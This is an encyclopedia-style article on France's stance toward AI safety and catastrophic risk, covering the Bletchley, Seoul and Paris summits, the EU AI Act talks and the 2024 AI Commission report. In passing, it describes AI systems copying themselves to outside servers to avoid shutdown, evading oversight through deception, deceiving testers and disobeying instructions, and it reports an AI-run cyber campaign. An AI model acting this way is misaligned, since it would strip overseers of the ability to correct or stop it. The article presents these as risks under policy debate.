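# France's position on AI safety and catastrophic risk

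## Background: the risks in dispute, the earlier summits and who speaks for France

France's position on AI safety is how its government judges and handles the gravest risks of advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. In March 2024 a commission advising the government treated extinction by AI as hypothetical. In November 2026 France hosted and signed a declaration in which nine governments and nine AI companies promised to work on "model misalignment, including loss of control". The French presidency calls it the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

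### The risks and the words for them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry. Which models count as frontier models changes as companies release stronger ones.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, for example if a model guided a terrorist group through making a biological weapon. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In one scenario, AI systems run most industry and most armies, pursue aims nobody chose, and can no longer be switched off. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A model that copies itself to outside servers to avoid a shutdown is out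 of control even if it then does little damage. Researchers call the underlying fault misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intended.

These risks overlap, but one can arise without another. The terrorist in the first example has a model that follows every instruction. A government can therefore take AI-aided weapons seriously and still regard a runaway system as science fiction.

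In ordinary English, "safety" is not limited to such dangers. The narrower use spread with the international summits, beginning with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) mentions bias, privacy and fairness in a paragraph about AI in general. A separate, longer paragraph opens with "Particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The declaration has no passage on job losses or on the concentration of power in a few firms. Someone worried mainly about biased hiring tools or job losses may well call these safety problems, but at the summits they usually go by other names, such as ethics, inclusion or the future of work.

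The French word "sécurité" covers both protection from accidents and protection from attackers, which English splits into "safety" and "security". The Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) is called the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) in the presidency's English version. French can make the distinction, as the first sentence of the French text does with "sûre, sécurisée", but in political use "sécurité" tends to mean protection from attackers. In *ChatGPT, et après ?*, a report for the French Parliament's office for science and technology, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) discussed malicious software and the theft of sensitive data as "threats to sécurité". They treated existential risk separately, as a worry based on the "uncertain hypothesis" of AI that surpasses human abilities. They also wanted the coming Paris summit to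 look beyond "sécurité" and stop focusing exclusively on risks.

### What France agreed to at Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, attended the Bletchley summit, as did the European Union. Economy minister Bruno Le Maire and digital minister Jean-Noël Barrot represented France, as the deputy Constance Le Grip (2023) noted in *L’harmonisation des règles concernant l’intelligence artificielle*, a paper for the National Assembly's European affairs committee. A week before the summit, Piquard (2023) reported in *Le Monde* that French and European leaders saw the British focus on extreme risks as complementing the EU's planned AI law.

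In the declaration's key sentence, the signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They wrote that such harm could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential".

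The countries took on few obligations. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies based on it. They also accepted that national approaches might differ and that governance should be "pro-innovation and proportionate". A smaller group also discussed testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists France among the participants, along with Mistral AI, a Paris developer of language models then about seven months old.

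The next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced more specific language. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the government texts. In the leaders' declaration, France, nine other countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", so safety was already one theme of three. The ministers' statement of the following day, which France also joined, covers the risks in much more detail. Ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it had the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting without human approval. They acknowledged "the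 necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such models".

France had signed a statement that mentioned misalignment two and a half years before the Paris Call, and only two months after the AI Commission reported. Anyone who describes a French conversion in 2026 has to account for that. The Seoul wording is hedged (ministers wrote of "potential" capabilities and of the need for more data), and 27 countries negotiated the text under British and Korean chairmanship. It is good evidence that French ministers did not find the idea too outlandish to sign, but weak evidence of what Paris believed.

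Ministers in Seoul also agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks become severe without mitigation, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France.

Companies made parallel promises in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral AI, the only French signatory. Each undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, how the company would keep its models below them, and what it would do if a model came too close. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

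The UK government said that companies would take advice on the thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments, which for Mistral AI meant France. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that the documents commonly include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of the model's files against theft, limits on access, and conditions for halting a release. The scheme is weak because the commitments are voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and a company may change its approach as long as it explains why in public.

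The French meeting changed its name. In November 2023 Le Grip described it to fellow deputies as the second summit on "la sécurité de l'IA", but later, in Seoul, the leaders looked forward to an "AI Action Summit".

### Who speaks for France

The president has the final say. French presidents dominate foreign policy, which includes AI summits, and Emmanuel Macron's office issued the Paris Call. The prime minister directs the rest of the government and can create advisory bodies, as Élisabeth Borne did in September 2023 with the AI Commission. But according to an Assemblée nationale record, the commission handed its finished report to the president.

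Below them, responsibility for AI has shifted between ministerial posts. In 2023 Barrot handled it as digital minister under Le Maire, whose economy portfolio included "industrial and digital sovereignty". By April 2025 AI was part of a ministerial title. The Sénat's *Compte rendu analytique officiel* (2025) lists Clara Chappaz as minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs, and the Sénat (2026) still recorded answers from a ministry of that name on 1 January 2026. The foreign minister also speaks on AI, and looked back on the UN Security Council's dealings with it in the magazine *Le Grand Continent* (Puel, 2026, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*).

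France also has a national AI coordinator. Sabatou and colleagues found that the coordinator had no real authority over the national AI strategy, and that the post kept changing hands and was repeatedly vacant. They concluded that no one was directing the strategy, which shifted with the executive's announcements and events. By then the coordinator's office had moved from the state's digital directorate to the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, which helps companies grow.

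Macron appointed Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the AI Commission, as special envoy for the Paris summit. INESIA, a national institute set up in 2025, is responsible for technical work on evaluating models. Advisory bodies such as the AI Commission can shape the debate, but their reports are non-binding advice to the government, whereas a declaration signed by the president is a position of the state.

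### France and the EU's rules for general-purpose models

In autumn 2023 the French position faced a harder test than at any summit, because the text under negotiation would become law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as a regulation of uses. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, put heavy duties on risky ones, such as surgical robots, and leave most alone. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, but the member states still had to agree.

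France resisted, together with Germany and Italy. In a joint paper that November, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the paper's most important point was their opposition to statutory rules. Developers would publish model cards, documents with basic information about each model. There would be no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The governments based their proposal on the principle, quoted by TechInformed, that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such".

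The French side also had an industrial reason. Barrot called Parliament's position "excessive" and said it could keep European companies from building systems like ChatGPT, AI Business reported. He said the aim was to see European systems develop, not foreign ones set up in Europe. In a paper she presented on 15 November, two weeks after Bletchley, Le Grip, a member of Macron's party, argued that rules for foundation models should rest on proven risks. She said excessive constraints would apply too early in the chain from model to product, and so might stop a European industry from emerging.

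The joint paper is hard to reconcile with the Bletchley text. At Bletchley France agreed that catastrophic harm could stem from the capabilities of the models themselves, but in the joint paper it located the risk in their applications. That approach works well enough for a biased recruitment tool, since a regulator can act against the tool. It works badly for a model that deceives its testers or copies itself elsewhere, because the danger exists before anyone has built an application. A demand for proven risks also excludes, almost by definition, a catastrophe that has not happened yet. The two positions are compatible only if frontier risk is treated as a subject for research and diplomacy but not yet as a ground for legislation, which is roughly how France behaved.

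Critics offered Mistral as another explanation. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was making the same case in public. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced, he argued that the law bans malware but does not regulate the C programming language, which people can use to write it. Cédric O, Mistral's public affairs adviser, had advised Macron on the digital economy and then served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023.

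Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, called O Mistral's main lobbyist and credited him with an "outsized role" in the French position. It noted that he and Mensch both sat on the advisory committee that Borne had created, and that O had said "we need more regulation" while in office in 2022. The founder of another French AI company, Dust, wrote after a dinner with Macron that he had seen the country's leaders announce something based on what he had said a week earlier. In the Senate, Catherine Morin-Desailly told the prime minister that O and Mistral had influenced the government in an attempt to weaken the law, PYMNTS reported. Barrot denied any wrongdoing and replied that an independent body, the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, guards against conflicts of interest among former ministers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory,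 that authority had forbidden O to lobby his former colleagues in government.

O gave his own version under oath in May 2026, to a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), he insisted that his views had not changed "one iota". He favoured strict rules for risky uses, such as AI products for children, even where they hurt his new business. He opposed regulating a model's power, whether the model was used to study clouds or to recommend cat videos. He said there is no law on hammers, only a law against hitting people with them. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, answered that a hammer does not decide where to strike. She meant online platforms' algorithms, but her reply fits the loss-of-control argument even better. O also said that the provisions he objected to dated from September 2023, after his time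 in government, although Parliament had voted its duties for such models in June.

The record shows that the company had access to the government and that their arguments closely matched, but not that the company caused the government to take its position. Germany, which had its own national champion in Aleph Alpha, took the same line. The French government also wanted a domestic rival to OpenAI, so even without lobbying it had reason to worry that early regulation might be costly.

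The negotiators agreed on the Act on 9 December 2023, after a session of about 36 hours. Developers of general-purpose models would have to be transparent about their products. Heavier obligations would apply only to models trained with computing power above a threshold, which the final Act set at 10²⁵ operations. Corporate Europe Observatory considered this a victory for the industry, because most of the binding obligations that Parliament wanted had been dropped. In March 2024 it knew of only one system above the threshold, GPT-4.

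France had, however, lost on the principle. The Act covers the largest models whatever their use, as the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne observed in *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, and the self-regulation that the three governments had proposed did not replace binding law. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the result was "perfectly manageable for us". O still objected in 2026, when he told deputies that a threshold based on a model's power made no sense.

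## The AI Commission's report of March 2024 and the counter-report

Cédric O and Arthur Mensch argued against rules for foundation models while serving on the AI Commission, which the government set up on 19 September 2023 to advise on France's AI strategy. Its co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure and later became Macron's envoy for the Paris summit. The commission delivered its report to the president on 13 March 2024, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from CASD, a French centre that gives researchers secure access to data.

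### The members, the brief and the bill

The other 13 members came from business, research, law and the trade unions. They included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist; Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind; Gilles Babinet, co-chair of the national digital council; and Franca Salis-Madinier, a trade unionist. A chart in *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), the English edition of the Commission's report, groups the team's expertise under five headings: sovereignty and competitiveness, research and training, ethics and society, public service, and international affairs. Safety has no heading of its own, and no member was known mainly for work on the dangers of advanced models.

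The government had asked for proposals to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". This was a brief for a growth strategy, which explains much of how the report divides its space between topics. Over about five months the members met weekly, held hearings with some 600 people and collected nearly 7,000 answers through a government consultation app. They gave the text their "general approval", and the recommendations represent "a majority consensus", so nobody can attribute a given sentence to a particular member.

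The commission made 25 recommendations and put their cost at about €5 billion a year for five years. It wanted a €10 billion investment fund, a tax credit for training models in France, easier access to health data and less paperwork for public researchers. It estimated that automation could double France's annual growth for a time, adding between €250 billion and €420 billion to GDP after ten years. The itemised costs come to €27 billion, including €7.7 billion for semiconductors and €5.5 billion for modernising public services. About 1% of the total goes to French, European and global governance.

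### Why the commission answered "No"

The first part of the report is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". In one chapter, the commission asks "Should we be afraid of AI?" and answers, "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." It then rules out the end of humanity, but only for "today's AI".

The commission begins its case with past fears of technology. People once feared, wrongly, that the speed of trains would blind passengers. They also worried about the air in railway tunnels, which were long considered dangerous enough to need the authorities' attention. In 1900 people feared electrocution in the street. The commission concluded that AI, too, carries real risks, and that the response should be proportionate and not deprive the country of the benefits. It added that there will be many tools containing AI rather than a single "AI", so a medical tool and an advertising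 tool need different precautions. France had taken much the same view in the AI Act talks.

The comparison with trains is weaker evidence than the commission needed. It is a fair warning against trusting public alarm, since some past alarms were false, but others were justified, and the history of railways doesn't show which kind the fear of extinction is. A train also has no objectives and cannot behave differently when an inspector is on board. People worry about loss of control because they expect advanced systems to differ from ordinary tools in these two respects, and the chapter discusses neither.

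The commission then divided the risks into three classes:

- Risks of imperfection come from systems that work with probabilities and make mistakes. A lawyer in the United States relied on court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The commission expected technical progress to remove some of these faults, but thought that others, such as those caused by biased training data, would persist.
- Risks of malicious use include cybercrime, disinformation and weapons.
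- Systemic risks affect society as a whole, for example through changes in employment or the concentration of the most advanced systems in a few countries and companies.

A chart beside the text also lists "critical emergent behavior" and "systemic accident". Both could cover a system that escapes human control, but the chapter explains neither.

The report discusses extinction under systemic risks. The commission wrote that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, "let alone" pose an existential threat. It said such prospects were "still hypothetical", might never materialise and could not be the "alpha and omega" of France's approach. But because they "call for vigilance", the commission thought it "essential" that France be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks, and that it have the governance to respond.

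In a few lines, the report argues that an AI would have to outdo people at everything before it could threaten humanity, that no present system does, and that a government should not organise its whole policy around an event that may never happen. The introduction lends this some support by explaining that a language model continues a text by assigning probabilities to the next word, and by stating that such models "do not understand the meaning of words". It also warns that a high score on a bar exam, though evidence of legal competence in a person, may not be evidence of it in a model.

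The first step is the weakest, because a system far better than people at hacking and deception could do enormous damage even if it were very bad at many other things. The second step is about the systems of early 2024, but the warnings were mostly about their successors. The last step is stronger, since a government can spend serious money on preventing extinction without making it the centre of its policy. It is therefore fairest to judge the commission by what it proposed to do about a risk it had called hypothetical but had not dismissed.

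### A future with machines that surpass people

The commission did answer yes to the question in a later chapter's title, "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?" It expected machines to overtake people gradually in "many, many areas", over an uncertain period. Models would learn to reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world. By the end of the decade they would probably assist people in every task, perhaps as personal assistants that take over tedious work. Robots would take longer, because the tasks people find easy are often the hardest for machines.

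This is in tension with the earlier chapter, which treats superiority in all tasks as a hypothesis that may never come true. In the later chapter, machines overtake people in "an ever-increasing number of areas". The commission's confidence that superiority "will not be sudden" reconciles the two. If progress is slow, institutions can adapt and correct mistakes as they appear. But the later chapter gives no evidence that progress will be slow, and its only footnote on general AI supports a definition. Gradual progress also offers no protection if nobody can tell when a system has begun to work against its operators.

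The chapter does describe a dystopia, in which information bubbles weaken democracy, workers are out of place beside more competent machines, and a few companies absorb most of the value in the economy. In this future, people misuse machines or profit unfairly from them, but the machines remain under human control.

The commission warned that France must rise to the challenge of AI or "risk losing control of our future". By this it meant dependence on American and Chinese technology, whereas safety researchers worry about losing control of AI itself. The remedy for dependence is to build more AI at home, but building faster may well increase the risk that concerns safety researchers.

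### What it proposed to do about new risks

The commission counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI governance and found them scattered and non-binding. It recommended that France use the coming summit to launch a World AI Organization, founded by treaty and starting with a coalition of like-minded countries. The organization would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. It would also assess the state of knowledge, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change, and steer projects of general interest. A separate fund of about €500 million a year would pay for such projects.

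States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats, and researchers, companies, non-profit bodies and territories would share the rest. The commission included these other members because it thought states alone could not govern a technology that large private companies develop. Companies would therefore help write the standards that bind them. The commission tried to limit this problem by giving the auditing work to a specialised body with "strong guarantees of impartiality". The plan has no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release and no procedure for stopping such a model.

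In the same chapter, the commission wrote that talk of existential risk had prevailed at the Bletchley summit, which it called the "London summit", and that France had promoted a vision that also emphasised the benefits of AI. It thought this position could help other countries to agree.

The commission's plan for evaluation inside France was more modest. It said authorities, companies and users all needed to know whether a system was reliable, and cited failures such as discrimination, leaks of confidential data and chatbots that threaten their users. It called red teaming, in which independent testers attack a system to find its faults, "very promising", but noted that nobody agreed on what a thorough test looked like. It also wanted tools to detect cyber attacks by or against AI models. These aims are sensible, and achieving them would help a country notice a dangerous model.

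But the commission rejected a single authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'". It argued that one office would make the French system less resilient and would keep sector regulators from learning about AI. It wanted each regulator to handle AI in its own sector, such as medicine or finance, with shared technical support. This design is reasonable for the AI Act's rules on products, but it is a poor fit for the risks the commission had just said called for vigilance, because a model that deceives its testers is not a problem specific to any sector. In one chapter the commission asked for a capacity to evaluate "the most advanced AI systems", but in another it designed a network "as close as possible to usage".

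The commission budgeted €15 million over five years for this recommendation, less than 0.06% of the plan's total. That is a quarter of what it set aside for AI in culture and the media, and about one five-hundredth of the money for semiconductors. Evaluation costs much less than chip-making, so the comparison with semiconductors proves little by itself. Still, €3 million a year, divided among public and private bodies and covering everything from recruitment tools to medical devices, could not have paid for much work on frontier models. INESIA, the evaluation institute created later, adopted the idea in some form.

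### The counter-report and its charges

Volunteers from Pause IA, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, replied with *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), which inverts the title of the commission's report. The volunteers spent about 400 hours on it, had 14 experts review it and won the support of five organisations. Pause IA was promoting a policy, so its criticisms are best checked against the commission's text.

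The commission wrote that "60 AI experts and world-famous personalities" had signed a declaration in spring 2023 that put the risk of extinction on a par with pandemics and nuclear conflict, but its footnote cites the wrong document. The declaration it describes is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued on 30 May 2023, which more than 350 people had signed at publication. The footnote cites *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit.

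The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while the statement asked only that the world treat extinction risk as a priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement. A reader who followed the footnote would find the disputed demand for a moratorium and miss the milder claim. The figure of 60 also makes the concern look more marginal than it was. None of this affects the logic of the commission's answer, but it does suggest that a team of 15 members and 15 rapporteurs did not look very closely at the best-known statement of the view it was rejecting.

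The counter-report also alleged conflicts of interest, naming LeCun, Mensch, O and Barral. LeCun and Barral worked for companies that develop frontier models, and Mensch and O had ties to Mistral. The commission listed its members without their employers and said that they served "in a personal capacity". It also declared that it had worked independently "of the executive and legislative powers", but this declaration did not mention companies.

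Several recommendations suited these employers. Mistral stood to gain from public money for French AI companies and from cheaper computing power. Meta and Mistral released models openly, and the commission backed an open ecosystem, although it acknowledged that open access could give people with malicious intent access to powerful models. Other passages were unfavourable to these employers. The commission named Google, Amazon and Microsoft as dominant in cloud computing, and wanted tougher competition policy and transparency about training data.

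The financial explanation is weaker on extinction. The heads of three leading laboratories had at least as much money at stake as the commission's members, and they signed the statement. LeCun had publicly dismissed the danger before the commission existed. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed. The field's most eminent researchers were divided, and the commission had a member from only one side. It could have corrected for this by setting out the other side's reasoning, but it did not do so in its chapters on fear and on smarter machines. The allegation is strongest as a complaint about disclosure and balance, and does not show that the members wrote what their employers wanted.

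### The co-chairs before Parliament

On 26 March 2024, two weeks after delivering the report, Aghion and Bouverot appeared before deputies and senators. *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), the record kept by Parliament's office for science and technology (OPECST), does not mention extinction, loss of control or biological weapons. The office's president, Stéphane Piednoir, opened by saying that France needed less science fiction and more action, but by science fiction he meant mass unemployment and miraculous growth.

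Bouverot described the commission's attitude as "reasoned optimism". She said that AI, like any technology, carried risks, "notably" social and environmental ones, and that France should not repeat its experience with social networks, whose dangers it had recognised too late. When a senator asked about deepfakes, she pointed to watermarks that identify AI-generated videos, penalties for fraudulent use, and public education from nursery school onwards. Another senator asked how local authorities could protect themselves against cyber attacks, but the record contains no reply.

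Aghion presented AI as a tool that would take over tedious tasks and leave people more time for creative ones. He told OPECST that "the great risk" would be to miss out on AI. He also said in passing that AI "can improve itself", and gave this as one reason to expect faster research and growth. Many safety researchers regard self-improvement as a main route to loss of control, because a system could improve faster than people can check it, but nobody in the room asked him about this.

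Bouverot regretted that the commission had not dealt better with AI's environmental impact, and Aghion thought the subject probably deserved its own report. The co-chairs made no similar concession about extreme risks, but no parliamentarian had pressed them for one. In 2026, O still held the commission's view of AI as a tool, comparing it to a hammer.

### Weapons, cyber attacks and autonomous systems

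The commission made two testable claims about malicious use. It wrote that generative AI did not appear to make "physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier" to produce than an online search did. It also saw "nothing to suggest" that AI would permanently shift the balance between cybercriminals and defenders, provided the defenders could adopt the technology.

The only source for the first claim is a January 2024 study by Christopher Mouton and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They had teams play attackers planning a large-scale biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The plans of the two groups did not differ significantly in viability. That was good evidence about the models of 2023, and the commission was right to use it. But the commission wrote about producing weapons, while the study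 covered only planning and did not look at chemical or other non-biological weapons.

The finding soon looked outdated. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Anthropic did this as a precaution and had not shown that the model could provide such help. But a developer with access to its own test results was no longer willing to give the assurance that the commission had given. France's position had already shifted somewhat by May 2024, when it joined the ministers' statement in Seoul.

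The cyber forecast is harder to refute, partly because of how the commission phrased it. A "permanent" change takes years to establish, and any success by attackers could be explained by defenders having been slow to adopt AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases, and that the AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude to analyse the attack, as the commission would have hoped. The episode shows that attackers gained speed and needed fewer people, but it does not settle who will have the advantage in the long run. Small towns like those the senator had asked about would also find it hard to meet the commission's condition that defenders adopt AI.

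CeSIA, the French safety non-profit, raised the issue of autonomous systems in its own critique in 2024. Later developments have made the commission's forecast of personal assistants supporting people by the end of the decade look too modest. In a study on the AI revolution up to 2035 for the Jacques Delors Institute, a think tank, Barichella (2026) described AI as already carrying out whole areas of work, including software development and academic research, without step-by-step human intervention. Barichella also wrote that engineers working on the next generation of systems had reported worrying behaviour, notably disobedience to instructions. This account is second-hand, and disobedience can mean anything from a skipped step to sabotage. Barichella nevertheless called for "kill switches" that can deactivate a system instantly and for rapid channels to report problems, neither of which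 the commission had proposed in its chapter on evaluation.

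## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

In March 2024, Macron asked Bouverot, whose commission reported that month, to organise the Paris summit, according to a handbook by AFNU (2025), the French association for the United Nations. India co-chaired the summit, which took place at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025.

France, as host, named the meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety" that Britain had used. The British and American governments accepted the new name in Seoul, eight months before Donald Trump returned to office, so the change was not a concession to his administration.

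### The agenda and the reasons for it

Macron also set the five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Each theme had its own contact group from the summer of 2024. The work group brought together about 40 government representatives with employers, unions and researchers. The French Foreign Ministry's English page, *AI Action Summit*, lists three objectives: wide access to "independent, safe and reliable AI", AI that does less damage to the environment, and global governance that is "both effective and inclusive".

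The summit dealt with safety mainly under the heading of trust. In a memo reviewing the summit week, the French Foreign Ministry wrote that AI raises questions of security and safety, from "the most extreme risks" to deepfakes, fraud and stolen data. Its examples come only from the everyday end of that range: $12 billion of AI-assisted fraud in 2023 and a Hong Kong company that lost $26 million to a deepfake. The governance group also had safety within its scope. Singh and Verdier, its Indian and French co-chairs, reported in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups had met over seven months. The participants were mapping the field, from technical standards to safety frameworks, which is a much smaller task than agreeing on limits.

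Bouverot explained the approach to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February, five days before the summit opened. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), she wanted to make the subject "more concrete", with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She openly stated the economic aim of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. They would compete with the United States and China through their talent and open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. She described this as a third way, based on smaller models for specific uses.

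She also hoped to calm people. She said that the more they understood and tried AI, the more they would see that it "is not science fiction" but a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks. She later thanked a deputy for noticing that the discussion had moved from science fiction to concrete cases.

She never said which fears she considered science fiction, and the deputies didn't press her. They asked about jobs, energy, rare earths, biased facial recognition and foreign interference, but not about loss of control or biological weapons. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, mentioned "alarmists" who stress potentially existential risks, and nobody took up the point.

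The most relevant remark came from Benoît Tabaka of Google France, who said his company had kept its most powerful model, Gemini, closed so that it could control how people used it. Bouverot's enthusiasm for open source is hard to reconcile with that kind of control, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. Her preference for small, specialised models reduces the danger from French products but not from the largest models, which other countries were building and which an international summit was well placed to discuss.

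Parliament's technology office had also wanted an end to the exclusive focus on risks. Alexandre Sabatou presented its requests for the summit on 28 November 2024, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Office parlementaire d’évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques* (2024). The office wanted participants to endorse a broad approach to AI in a formal declaration, place global governance under the United Nations instead of about ten competing projects, and begin a regulatory framework that drew on the work of the OECD and the EU. It also asked for a joint programme with Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain, seats for a deputy and a senator on the steering committee, and the addition of education and digital sovereignty to the summit's themes.

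Sabatou's co-rapporteur, Corinne Narassiguin, told the same meeting that people who fear existential risk often favour transhumanist solutions, citing Elon Musk's wish to merge people with machines. But Musk's solution may be bad even if the danger is real, and many researchers who share the fear do not want any such solution.

### The statement and its two predecessors

The summit ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the Élysée published in French as the *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). The Prime Minister of Canada published the English text, listing 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a total of 61 countries and regional blocs. A deputy from Macron's party later told the National Assembly that more than a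 hundred countries had signed, but that was the number of countries that took part.

The signatories agreed on six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, and better international coordination. Some of them launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. They also welcomed a joint observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and supported a network of observatories on AI and jobs.

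The summit statement does mention safety, despite the common complaint that it was absent. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", wrote that its benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and put safety first in their list of questions for a global debate on governance. They also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to international cooperation on AI safety. However, the word "risks" appears only once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which in practice means disinformation. The statement does not explain why governments had started holding summits on AI safety.

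| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | "Severe risks", including help with weapons and evasion of human oversight | Not mentioned |
| Risk thresholds | Not mentioned | Ministers plan to develop proposals before the French summit | Not mentioned |
| Company obligations | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | Governments recognise developers' "particular responsibility"; 16 companies make separate promises | Signatories "note" the earlier voluntary commitments |

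The omission of thresholds is the hardest to defend. In the Seoul text published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, French ministers said they aimed to develop proposals "for consideration in advance of" the meeting in France. France chaired that meeting nine months later, but the final statement contains neither proposals nor a new date for them.

The Paris signatories used the verb "note" for the companies' commitments, as the leaders in Seoul had, so it need not be read as a snub. But they left out the Seoul leaders' recognition that frontier developers have a particular responsibility. In the Bletchley declaration, published by the UK government, governments had also encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The companies' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which made it the natural moment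 to check who had delivered, but the statement contains no such check.

In Paris, the summit process lost a shared description of the danger and an unfinished task that had a deadline. France did not weaken any law there, since none of the three texts was binding.

### Why Britain and the United States refused

The British government said it agreed with much of the text. It objected that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. In July, Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same reasons in almost the same words in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

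Britain's explanation for not signing the statement is thin. A note to the statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits it to civil uses of AI. This limit does not readily account for Britain's complaint about national security because, according to the note, earlier summits had taken the same approach, and Britain had hosted one and co-chaired the other. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied following Washington. Both the government and the safety researchers wanted more attention to grave dangers, but the government did not mention loss of control.

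The United States declined to give its reasons, the *Law Gazette* reported, so the best guide to them is Vice-President JD Vance's speech. According to the *Spectator*'s transcript, he told the leaders that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off. On this reading, the Americans objected to international rules altogether, while the British wanted clearer ones.

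France left catastrophic risk out of the text, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, still refused to sign. This weakens one possible defence of the omission, that a host might reasonably drop a divisive subject to keep the most important country's support. About twice as many states signed as at Bletchley. CSIS observed that inviting more than a hundred countries made consensus much harder but served France's goal of attracting interest and investment.

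### The €109 billion

The French technology newsletter cafetech reported in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* that Macron had announced the main investment figure on television the evening before the summit. In his speech closing the first day, Macron spoke of €109 billion of private investment, French and foreign, and called it comparable in scale to recent American plans after accounting for the size of the two markets (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025).

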